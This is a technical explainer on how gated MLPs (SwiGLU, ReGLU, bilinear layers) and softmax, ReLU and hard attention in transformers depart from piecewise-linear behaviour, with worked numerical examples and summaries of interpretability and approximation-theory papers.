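Yang and colleagues tried the reverse, because storing a smooth function's inputs for the gradient calculation takes a lot of memory. They kept GELU or SiLU for the output and replaced its derivative with a step function. For SiLU, the step function takes these values:

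| Pre-activation | Slope used for the gradient |
|---|---|
| Below −6.3 | 0 |
| −6.3 to 0 | −0.041 |
| 0 to 6.3 | 1.040 |
| Above 6.3 | 1 |

Fine-tuned with the step function as the derivative, the 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 39.9% on MMLU, compared with 40.8% with the true derivative. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% and 46.7%, respectively. An image transformer fine-tuned with a similar derivative for GELU reached 89.3%, compared with 89.2% with the true one. Fine-tuning can evidently tolerate a crude derivative. These results do not show that the network is piecewise linear, because its outputs still came from the smooth function. They also do not show that neurons with negative inputs can do without a gradient, since the step function gives most of them a small one.

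### Why developers keep SwiGLU

The main benefit of exact zeros is speed, but the size of the speedup depends on the hardware and how many requests it processes at once. In *Stochastic activations*, 90% sparsity made a model run 1.65 times as fast on a single processor core. GPUs are harder to speed up this way because they divide work among many parallel threads, and irregular zeros leave some threads with more work than others.

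Shvetsov and colleagues note that the gains are largest when a model handles one request at a time. If each token activates 10% of neurons and different tokens use unrelated neurons, a batch of 32 tokens needs about 97% of the neurons. A company serving many users at once would therefore save little computation and still have any loss in quality.

Squared ReLU can match or beat smooth activations, but it amplifies extreme values. In GPT-nano's second layer, the range of values entering the down projection was about 42 with ReLU and reached 1,055 with squared ReLU in the worst of three runs. Clipping the values at 50 removed the spikes without raising the loss. So a developer with a working SwiGLU recipe would have to adjust other parts of training for an uncertain gain.

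### Which replacements restore linear regions

Mirzadeh and colleagues converted Falcon and Llama to ReLU, but only Falcon gains exact linear regions inside its MLPs. Llama's MLPs still multiply each gate neuron's output by the linear branch, so the result is quadratic wherever the gate is on. The ReLU versions of OPT and GPT-nano also have exact linear regions in their MLPs.

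## SwiGLU: a product of two projections

A gated block passes its input through two matrices where a plain MLP has one, and multiplies the results. In SwiGLU, the version in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the output is

D(SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

Here x is the normalized vector that enters the block, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W produces the gate branch, V produces the linear branch, and D maps the products to the residual stream. A neuron with gate weights w and linear weights v contributes SiLU(w·x)(v·x) times its column of D.

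The original gated linear unit (GLU) of 2017 used the logistic function σ for the gate. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tested versions that replaced σ with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, called ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU. Gemma models use GEGLU. Because a gated block has three matrices instead of two, developers usually give it fewer neurons to keep the number of weights the same. For example, the small character-level model from the first section has 1,536 neurons per MLP, and a gated version with the same number of weights would have 1,024.

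### One term for each branch

Both factors depend on x, so the product rule gives two terms for the gradient of a neuron's output:

SiLU(w·x) v + (v·x) SiLU′(w·x) w

The first term describes how the linear branch changes while the gate stays still, and the second how the gate changes while the linear branch stays still. For the whole block, with diag(·) placing a vector on the diagonal of a matrix, the Jacobian is

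D [diag(SiLU(Wx)) V + diag(Vx ⊙ SiLU′(Wx)) W]

The two pre-activations of the running example can serve as the branches of one gated neuron, with x₁ − x₂ as the gate and x₁ + x₂ − 2 as the linear branch. At (3, 1) both equal 2. SiLU(2) is 1.762, so the neuron's output is 3.523. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.091. The gradient is the sum of the linear branch's term, (1.762, 1.762), and the gate's term, (2.182, −2.182), which is (3.943, −0.420).

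Leaving out the gate's term would give the wrong sign for the effect of x₂. With the gate frozen, raising x₂ appears to raise the output, but it actually lowers it because the gate closes faster than the linear branch grows. A later section covers the uses of the frozen version.

A single gated neuron keeps some exact linearity. If the input moves in a direction that leaves w·x unchanged, the gate is constant and the output is exactly linear, whatever the gate function. In the example, this happens along the direction (1, 1). A neuron with 384 inputs has 383 independent directions like this. But the neurons in a layer of 1,024 normally share none of them, because their gate weights together span all 384 dimensions.

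### Why a ReLU gate is not enough

A ReLU gate restores the boundaries between cells but not the linear maps inside them. A ReGLU neuron outputs zero where its gate is off, and where the gate is on it outputs (w·x)(v·x), which is quadratic in x.

The simplest case has one input, with both weights equal to 1:

| Unit | Output at x = 1, 2, 3 | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
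| ReGLU | 1, 4, 9 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| SwiGLU | 0.73, 3.52, 8.57 | 1.66, 3.94, 6.12 | 2.16, 2.28, 2.08 |

When a ReGLU neuron's two sets of weights are equal, as they are here, it becomes the squared ReLU used in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. For large positive x, SwiGLU approaches the same parabola, x², and its second derivative approaches 2.

With many inputs, the second derivatives of an open ReGLU neuron form the matrix wvᵀ + vwᵀ, which is constant within the cell. It has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖ and w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖. Unless w and v are parallel, one is positive and the other negative, so the output is a saddle, curving upwards in one direction and downwards in another. In the running example, the matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). With a ReLU gate, raising x₁ by 0.1 from (3, 1) changes the output from 4 to 4.41, while the linear estimate from the Jacobian is 4.40.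 The same step gives the same error of 0.01 anywhere inside the cell.

The four properties from the first section therefore change as follows in a single ReGLU layer without biases:

| Property in a ReLU layer | Counterpart in a ReGLU layer |
|---|---|
| Constant Jacobian | Constant second derivatives |
| Sign code fixes an affine map | Gate signs fix a quadratic map |
| Flat boundaries | Flat boundaries |
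| Jacobian times input equals the output | Jacobian times input equals twice the output |

This description is still finite and exact, and it applies to the MLPs of the Llama model that Mirzadeh and colleagues retrained with a ReLU gate. It becomes harder to use as layers are added. Suppose a neuron in the next layer opens when the example neuron's output exceeds 1. Its boundary is the curve (x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 1)² = 1, which is a hyperbola instead of a bent line. Each extra layer also doubles the degree of the polynomial. Even without attention and normalization, 32 gated layers in a row would compute polynomials of degree up to 2³², or about four billion, inside each cell.

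Real models use SiLU for the gate, which blurs these cells. A SwiGLU neuron differs from its ReGLU counterpart by the gap between SiLU and ReLU multiplied by the linear branch, which is at most 0.278 × |v·x| in magnitude. This bound grows with |v·x|, so the absolute error has no fixed limit, unlike in an ungated layer. When the gate is open, the relative error depends only on the gate's pre-activation, and is 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4.

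### Four combinations of signs

A ReLU neuron is either on or off. A gated neuron has two pre-activations, each of which can be positive or negative. With both at a size of 2, the four combinations give:

| Gate branch | Linear branch | SwiGLU output | ReGLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | −4 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.48 | 0 |

When the SiLU gate is open, a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream if the linear branch is positive and subtracts it if the linear branch is negative. When the gate is closed, its value is slightly negative, so the contribution changes sign and becomes smaller.

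Only a change in the gate's sign marks a boundary between cells. Where the linear branch crosses zero, the output passes smoothly through zero and the formula stays the same. The linear branch's sign is also partly a convention, because flipping the signs of both v and the neuron's output vector leaves the model unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. The sign is therefore meaningful only together with the output vector.

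*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's behaviour by these combinations. Gerstner and Schütze ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of the kind of text it was trained on. For every neuron, they recorded how often each combination occurred and which 16 texts produced the strongest values for each.

One neuron in the last layer shows why the sorting matters. Its output vector promotes the word "again", while its gate and linear weights both point towards "minus again". The gate was positive and the linear branch negative for 67.7% of tokens, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected the branches to usually agree in sign because their weights are so similar. For those tokens, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", with no obvious link to "again".

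The interpretable cases were the 17.34% of tokens where both branches were negative. The correct next word in these cases was often "again", as in "once again". When the model already favours "again", the input points away from both sets of weights, so both branches are negative. Their product is positive, and the neuron strengthens the prediction of "again". A ReLU gate would output zero for all of these tokens. A list of the neuron's largest positive outputs would also miss them, because it would contain only tokens where both branches were positive, which showed no clear pattern.

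Gerstner and Schütze chose this single neuron as an illustration and judged its patterns by reading examples. It still shows that a neuron's most intelligible behaviour can lie entirely on the side of the boundary where a ReLU would output zero.

In their earlier study of 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze also studied what gated neurons do from the weights alone, by comparing the direction of each neuron's linear weights with that of its output vector. The typical neuron strengthened what its linear branch detected in early and middle layers, but weakened it in the last layers. Many neurons had gate and linear weights that were nearly at right angles yet seemed to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because the output is large only when both detectors respond. In their 2026 work, they add that the gates of neurons that weaken what they detect tend to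 be open more often.

### Splitting neurons into poles

A coarser division uses only the sign of the final product. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire treats each neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these numbers preliminary and notes that they depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

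Poles make sense for gated neurons because an open gate can produce large outputs of either sign, whereas a GELU neuron's output never goes below −0.17. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose gate is open only when its output is negative. Subtracting its output vector promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the biblical Gospels and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

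But each pole includes two of the four sign combinations. In the "again" neuron, the positive pole contains both the readable cases, where both branches were negative, and the unreadable ones, where both were positive. This mixing matters less if only strong outputs count, because a closed gate passes at most 0.278 times the magnitude of the linear branch.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that strong outputs account for most of neurons' influence. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons had most of their influence when their output was in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Setting the weakest 92.2% of outputs in the selected experts to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The paper separately examines double-negative activations as a way to restore the model's reasoning.

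That degree of sparsity is not typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. An approximate code that lists only the strong neurons would therefore still be long for these models, and longer for the larger ones.

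### Curved pieces fit curved functions

Shazeer did not explain why gated blocks work better and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) proposes that the quadratic pieces are the reason. To argue this, Queiruga compares how fast plain and gated networks improve as they gain neurons.

Let f be a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. A network with one input and one hidden layer has n neurons whose boundaries are spaced h = 1/n apart, so that one more neuron switches on at each boundary from left to right.

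Each new neuron in a ReLU network can change the slope, which gives one adjustable number per piece, just enough to match f at the next boundary. Between boundaries the network is a straight line, so it misses the curvature of f. The leading term of the error is f″x(x − h)/2, where x is the distance from the left end of the piece and h is the piece's width. Its root mean square over the piece is f″h²/√120.

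In a ReGLU network, each new neuron can change the slope and the curvature independently. One of these changes makes the network match f at the next boundary, and the other cancels the f″ term. The remaining error is f‴(x³ − h²x)/6, with a root mean square of about f‴h³/21.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore divides the error by four in a ReLU network and by eight in a ReGLU network.

Queiruga tested this by fitting 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) at 10,000 points with networks of 1 to 50 neurons. Training used Newton's method at high numerical precision so that poor optimization would not hide the networks' limits. The predicted errors scale as n^−2 and n^−3, where n is the number of neurons. The measured exponents were −2.13 and −3.08, or −2.18 and −3.12 when counting parameters instead of neurons.

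Each gated neuron has more weights than a plain one, but the advantage remains after accounting for this. Queiruga reports that 15 gated neurons can reach the same error as 50 plain ones, which means 76 parameters instead of 151 for a network with one input and one output.

The exponents were closer to zero for functions with more inputs:

| Problem | Inputs | Plain MLP | GLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
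| sin(4x) sin(4y) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (synthetic) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Friedman 2 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 |
| Friedman 3 (synthetic) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Airfoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

On the airfoil data, doubling the number of neurons would reduce the error by 16% in a plain MLP and 24% in a gated one. On house prices, it would reduce the error by 6% in both.

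Queiruga also tried multiplying by a third projection, which makes the pieces cubic. The expected exponent was −4 and the measured one was −3.55, which is still better than the GLU's.

The theory is sound for one input and a ReLU gate, but a language model is far from that setting. Queiruga acknowledges that the functions inside real models may not be smooth enough to benefit and that the effect may not dominate in large models. The comparison with plain ReLU networks is also a problem, because they are limited to an exponent of −2 by their straight pieces. GELU is curved, and Liu and colleagues proved that networks with smooth activations can take advantage of very smooth targets without gating. So the theory explains why ReGLU should beat ReLU, but it does not establish that SwiGLU should beat GELU, which was the choice developers faced.

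Lyu and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to faster training. They study the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entry for each pair of training examples measures how similarly the network's outputs on the two examples respond to changes in its weights. The number of training steps needed grows with the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Gating multiplies each entry by roughly the dot product of the two inputs divided by d, the number of input dimensions. For a two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs and n examples, this reduces the condition number from order n/d to order n/d².

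Both explanations could be true, because Queiruga's is about the best fit a network can reach and Lyu and colleagues' is about how quickly training reaches it. Only Queiruga's explanation depends on the shape of the regions.

### Bilinear layers have no regions

The product is already nonlinear, so a gated block does not need a gate function. Without one, the block is a bilinear layer, D(Wx ⊙ Vx). It has no boundaries and no sign code, because the same quadratic formula holds for every input. Lee Sharkey, a lead author of the polytope paper, suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret.

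Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how to do it. They start by choosing an output direction, such as the one that stands for the digit 5 in an image classifier. Each neuron contributes the product (w·x)(v·x), which equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. Adding up the matrices wvᵀ, weighted by how much each neuron contributes to the chosen direction, gives one interaction matrix. Since the same x appears on both sides, the matrix can be replaced by its symmetric half, Q, without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the output becomes

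λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Without its bias, the running example has the branches x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Their product is x₁² − x₂², so the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. At (3, 1), the neuron's output is 2 × 4 = 8, and the eigenvectors contribute 9 and −1. ReLU networks without biases also allow the output to be split exactly into separate contributions, but here the same split applies to every input. Adding an input that always equals 1 extends the method to layers with biases.

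In classifiers of handwritten digits, few of the eigenvalues were large. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 looked like its upper stroke in different positions, and then its lower curve. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues report a drop of only 0.01% when keeping a handful of eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

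Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a puzzle that earlier researchers had solved with the help of the training data and a hint. In the puzzle, a classifier had learned to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large eigenvector that computed the similarity. A squared term suits this rule because it gives the same value for a pattern and its opposite.

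That property is also a weakness, because one eigenvector can respond to two different things. In the earlier paper, an eigenvector for the digit 1 combined strokes with different slopes. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect more such mixtures in language models, whose inputs are sparser.

Depth is a more serious obstacle. In a model made only of bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it and produces a full set of eigenvectors there. With a width of 300, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three give up to 27 million. The eigenvector analysis also does not cover attention. For language models, Pearce and colleagues therefore analysed one layer at a time and used a separate method to find interpretable input and output directions. In a small model, they identified a circuit that reverses the sentiment of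 the next word after "not".

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that dropping the gate function reduced performance only slightly. Their bilinear language models reached the same loss as SwiGLU models when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter SwiGLU model, into a bilinear version. It needed little data to reach about the loss they would expect from a bilinear model trained from scratch.

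### A gate that keeps its sign

A bilinear gate can grow without limit in both directions, which makes gradients very large for large inputs and very small for small ones. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose a gate function that keeps the sign of its input but levels off. Writing sgn(z) for the sign of z, their Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS) is

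SQS(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

It gives 0.995 at z = 2, −0.995 at z = −2, and approaches 2 and −2 at the extremes. They compared it with four other gates in small networks:

| Gate | Digits, accuracy | Clothing images, accuracy | Clothing images, loss | Children's stories, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% | 0.532 | 1.9021 |
| GELU | 97.89% | 86.81% | 0.360 | 1.9061 |
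| SiLU | 97.80% | 86.77% | 0.361 | 1.9042 |
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% | 0.567 | 1.9065 |
| SQS | 97.85% | 86.16% | 0.389 | 1.9020 |

On clothing images, SQS closes most of the accuracy gap between the bilinear layer and SiLU. Abohwo and Mosen's results show lower final losses for GELU and SiLU than for SQS on the image tests, although they write in one passage that SQS has the lowest. The story models' losses differ by less than 0.005, which is too little to separate them, and each model has only four layers with a width of 128.

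The main aim was to keep the eigenvectors readable. The most important eigenvectors of an SQS network had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, and the less important ones at least 0.5. However, the eigenvalue formula no longer gives the network's output, because the decomposition uses the weights and ignores the gate function. The gate also brings back minor boundaries. It jumps from 0.01 to −0.01 in the formula above as z passes zero, so the layer's output is slightly discontinuous there.

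### Fitting a polynomial to an existing MLP

Most models already use GELU or SwiGLU, so researchers who want a polynomial have to approximate the MLP with one. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the best approximation when the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. The formulas use only the weights and those statistics.

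The best affine fit to an ungated MLP has the same form as a ReLU network's map on one cell, with each neuron's digit in the sign code replaced by its average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is the fraction of inputs for which the neuron is on. If a neuron's pre-activations have mean 0, its average slope is exactly ½ for ReLU, GELU and SiLU, so the three functions have the same best linear part and differ only in the constant and the curvature.

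Adding quadratic terms captures most of the rest for an ungated neuron. The following figures assume that every pre-activation follows the standard normal distribution and that a gated neuron's two branches are independent:

| Neuron | Variance explained by the best affine fit | By the best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 97% |
| GELU | 72% | 98% |
| ReGLU | 32% | 82% |
| SwiGLU | 12% | 82% |

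Gated neurons are much harder to approximate with an affine map, because most of their output comes from the product of the two branches. Even a quadratic approximation leaves nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained, because multiplying the gate's curvature by the linear branch gives a cubic term. Belrose and Rigg's formulas extend to gated blocks and to higher degrees.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The affine fit was good early on but deteriorated sharply between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic fit stayed nearly constant. They take this as a sign that the network learned linear features first and quadratic ones later.

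The approximations also predicted which input changes would make the network fail. Belrose and Rigg took the ten input directions that the affine fit relied on and removed them from the test images, starting with the most important. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

The quadratic fit in these experiments was only partly closed-form. The exact calculation required too much computation when each digit was modelled as its own normal distribution, so Belrose and Rigg solved a simpler version and then improved it by ordinary training. The number of coefficients would be a bigger problem in a transformer. A quadratic function of 384 numbers has 73,920 second-degree coefficients for each output, or 28 million for the small character-level model's MLP, which has only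 1.2 million weights.

A high share of explained variance also doesn't guarantee that a replacement will work, as the linear fit to Llama's first MLP showed in the previous section. Polynomials fit poorly far from the average input because they keep curving where ReLU and GELU straighten out. The best quadratic fit to a ReLU neuron with standard normal pre-activations is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z². At z = −4, where the neuron outputs 0, the fit gives 1.4, and at z = 4 it gives 5.4 instead of 4. Such values are very rare under a normal distribution, but the pre-activations of GPT-2's universal neurons are not normally distributed, so a polynomial would fit worst on the inputs best suited to a sign code.

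## Softmax attention: linear only while the attention weights are fixed

A transformer with ReLU in every MLP still has softmax attention. Each attention head resembles a gated block because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

### The two jobs of a head

A head projects every token's normalized vector to a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query q with the key k_j of each visible token and averages the values v_j. In a language model, the visible tokens are token i and those before it.

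```
q = W_Q x_i     k_j = W_K x_j     v_j = W_V x_j
score:    s_j = q · k_j / √d
weight:   p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))
output:   p_1 v_1 + … + p_n v_n
```

Here d is the dimension of the query vector and n is the number of visible tokens. The last line is a weighted sum of the values, which is linear in the token vectors if the weights p_j are held fixed. The weights are not linear in the token vectors, because each score multiplies one token vector by another and softmax then applies exponentials and a division.

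A change in the input changes the output through both the values and the attention weights. Raising one attention score s_j, with everything else unchanged, moves the output towards the value v_j at a rate equal to the weight p_j times the difference between v_j and the current output.

The smallest example has two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, a and b, with every projection equal to 1. For the second token, the scores are ab and b², so the first token leads by a gap of b(a − b) and its weight is σ(b(a − b)), where σ is the logistic function from SiLU. The output is

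b + (a − b)σ(b(a − b)).

If b = 1, this equals 1 + SiLU(a − 1), so a tiny attention head can compute SiLU exactly. Three values of a give gaps of 0.5, 2 and 8:

| a | Score gap | Larger weight | Sensitivity of the weight to the gap | Slope of the output in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1.091 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.002 |

If the weights were fixed, the slope in a would equal the larger weight. This estimate is good when the gap is 8, but about a fifth too low when the gap is 2. The error is worse for b, which affects the query as well as a key and a value. At a = 3 and b = 1, the true slope in b is 0.329, but fixing the weights gives 0.119.

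### Why ReLU MLPs do not help

Suppose the keys and values are fixed and only the query changes. The output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays bounded however far the query moves. Softmax attention is analytic, so a linear region anywhere would make the output affine everywhere. An affine function that is bounded over the whole space is constant, so a head whose output changes with the query has no linear region.

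This argument also holds when the MLPs use ReLU. Ignoring normalization, an MLP before the head gives it an affine function of the earlier input within each linear region, but the head's output is not affine in that input unless the attention weights happen to stay constant there. An MLP after the head multiplies this already nonlinear output by a matrix within each of its own linear regions.

Like a gated neuron, a single head is still exactly linear along some directions. In GPT-2 small, token vectors have 768 entries, while a head's queries and keys have 64 each. At least 640 independent directions therefore leave that head's scores unchanged, and its output is exactly linear along them. But the layer's 12 heads together have 1,536 query and key entries, more than the 768 in a token vector, so normally no direction leaves all the attention weights in the layer unchanged.

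### ReLU attention is a cubic spline

Replacing softmax with ReLU, applied to each score separately, can restore exact polynomial pieces. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) prove in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline* that the result is a cubic spline, a continuous function made of polynomial pieces of degree at most three. Each score is a product of two token vectors, so it has degree two. ReLU either keeps the score or replaces it with zero, and multiplying by a value vector raises the degree to three.

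In the two-token example, the ReLU head's output is a²b + b³ when a and b have the same sign and b³ when they have opposite signs. A sign code with one digit per query-key pair therefore determines a cubic polynomial instead of an affine map. Without biases, the Jacobian times the input equals the output for a ReLU layer, twice the output for a ReGLU layer, and three times the output for this head. At (a, b) = (3, 1), the head's output is 10 and the product is 30.

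The pieces usually have curved boundaries, because setting a score to zero gives a quadratic equation in the token vectors. Lai and colleagues show that t layers of ReLU attention and ReLU MLPs form a spline of degree up to 3^t, which is 531,441 for 12 layers. They also prove the converse, that every spline can be computed by some ReLU transformer, if a 1956 conjecture about splines is true. Their results cover residual connections but not normalization.

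Despite their paper's title, Lai and colleagues concede that softmax approximates ReLU poorly, and they recommend softplus as a smooth version. Softmax is a smooth approximation to picking the largest score, and its weights must sum to 1, whereas each ReLU weight depends on only one score. In the example at (3, 1), the ReLU weights are 3 and 1 and give an output of 10, compared with 2.762 from the softmax head.

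Trained softmax and ReLU heads can differ just as much. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares the two on a task that requires a response only at a trigger token. At all other positions, the softmax head put nearly all its weight on the first token. The ReLU head was about as accurate but put almost no weight there, since its weights did not have to add up to 1. The cubic spline therefore describes models with ReLU attention exactly, but it does not closely approximate an existing softmax model.

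### Hard attention and the power diagram

A second replacement, hard attention, stays closer to softmax. It is the limit of softmax attention as the temperature, a number that divides all the scores, goes to zero. All the weight then falls on the largest score, so each query attends to one key unless there is a tie. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) shows that, for fixed keys, hard attention divides the queries into a power diagram.

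A power diagram divides space among a set of points, called sites, each with a number attached. A location's power distance to a site is the squared distance minus the site's number, and the location belongs to the site with the smallest power distance. If all the numbers are equal, every location belongs to its nearest site. Raising a site's number enlarges its cell, the set of locations that belong to it, and shrinks its neighbours' cells.

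For attention, the sites are the keys, and each key's number is its squared length. To see why, expand the squared distance between a query and a key:

‖q − k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j + ‖k_j‖²

Subtracting ‖k_j‖² leaves ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j. Since ‖q‖² is the same for every key, the smallest power distance belongs to the key with the largest score. Two keys tie where

q·(k_j − k_l) = 0,

which is a flat boundary perpendicular to the difference between the keys. All the boundaries pass through the origin, so each cell is a cone, and lengthening a query never changes which key wins.

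For the keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and the query (1, 1), the unscaled scores are 2, 1 and −2, so (2, 0) has the highest score even though (0, 1) is nearest to the query. The power distances are −2, 0 and 6, which rank the keys in the same order, smallest first. If all keys had the same length, the nearest key would always have the highest score. A key can also have no cell. Adding the key (0.1, 0.1) would not change the existing cells, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three keys and one of them always has a higher score.

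Inside a cell, the output is the winning key's value, so it stays the same as the query changes. When the query crosses a boundary, the output jumps to the new winning key's value.

### Boundaries bend when the keys change

The boundaries are flat only in query space, with the keys held fixed. In a real prompt, queries and keys both come from the token vectors. Su and Liu point out that the conditions for a key to have the highest score are then generally quadratic in those vectors.

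Changing a single token is enough to bend a boundary. Suppose a token x in the plane can attend either to itself or to a fixed token y = (2, 0), with identity matrices for all the projections. The two scores tie when x·x = x·y, which gives

(x₁ − 1)² + x₂² = 1.

This is a circle. The head outputs y inside it, where y has the higher attention score, and x outside it. The output is exactly linear on each side, but the boundary is curved and the outer region isn't convex. Hard attention restores the constant Jacobian and the finite code from the first section's checklist, but not the flat boundaries.

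### How many regions hard attention can have

With n fixed keys, one head has at most n cells. Several heads divide the same space in different ways, and overlaying their boundaries gives one cell for each combination of winning keys that occurs. With 512 keys, eight heads allow up to 512⁸ cells, or about 5 × 10²¹, compared with 512 for one head. The attention matrices can have the same total number of weights in both cases, because developers make each head smaller when they use more heads.

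Su and Liu extend the count to L layers with H heads each and token vectors of width d. As the number of keys n grows, the largest possible number of linear regions grows in proportion to

- n^(HL) if H is less than d
- n^((d−1)L) if H is at least d.

The exponent stops growing with the number of heads because all the boundaries in a layer pass through the origin and divide space into cones. Counting cones in d dimensions is like counting regions on the surface of a sphere, which has only d − 1 dimensions.

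A model shaped like GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so its exponent is 144. For long enough prompts, doubling the number of keys would multiply the maximum by about 2 × 10⁴³.

These counts apply to a simplified transformer with hard attention, ReLU MLPs and no normalization, where only one token's vector varies and the keys stay fixed. For the algebra, Su and Liu also let the values change with the temperature, which does not happen in an ordinary transformer. The upper limit also assumes that no later boundary covers an entire cell formed by earlier layers.

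To show that the growth rate is attainable, Su and Liu choose weights that repeatedly fold the space onto itself. Their construction needs as many heads as the smaller of H and d − 1, each with queries of length two or more, and an MLP at least twice as wide as that number. The proof does not suggest that training finds such weights. In ReLU networks, Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer cells than the maximum.

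### The error for ordinary softmax

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the key with the highest score has the largest weight at every temperature. Soft and hard attention therefore have the same boundaries where the top key changes, but they give that key different amounts of weight.

If the winning score exceeds every other score by at least g, Su and Liu's bound on the difference between the soft output and the winning value is

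R(n − 1)e^(−g),

where R is the largest distance between the winning value and any other value. A similar bound holds for the Jacobian with respect to the query. Both errors fall exponentially as the query moves away from the boundaries.

With two tokens, the bound is close to the true error unless the gap is small. At a gap of 0.5, the bound is 0.61R and the true error is 0.38R. At a gap of 2, they are 0.14R and 0.12R, and at a gap of 8, both are 0.0003R.

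The factor n − 1 matters much more in a long prompt. If the highest-scoring token leads every other token by 8, it gets 99.97% of the weight when there is one other token, but only 74% when there are 1,023. To guarantee it 99%, the gap between the top two scores must be at least 4.6 with two tokens, 11.5 with 1,024 and 16.1 with 100,000. These are worst cases, because most other tokens in a real prompt have lower scores than the second-highest.

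### How peaked trained heads are

There is a theoretical reason to expect peaked heads. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a simplified head whose scores and values are trained directly. A token's score rises if its value is more useful than the current average, and it rises faster if the token already has a large weight. A larger weight also makes the token's value improve faster. They prove that with a classification loss, this feedback eventually puts all the weight on one token. With a squared-error loss, training can finish before that happens.

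Varre and colleagues also compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one that applied a logistic function to each score separately. The softmax heads gave their top token a clearly larger share of the total attention weight than the logistic heads did.

Few heads put nearly all their attention on a single token for most inputs. Researchers usually measure the spread of attention by its entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight.

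- *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) classifies the 100 heads of a model that applies the same blocks repeatedly. Only two had an entropy below 1.0, which with natural logarithms corresponds to an even spread over 2.7 tokens. Seven had an entropy above 4.0, or about 55 tokens.
- *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) lists the heads in Qwen3-0.6B with consistently extreme entropy across 11 tasks. Three of the model's 448 heads stayed below 0.06 and four stayed above 0.5.
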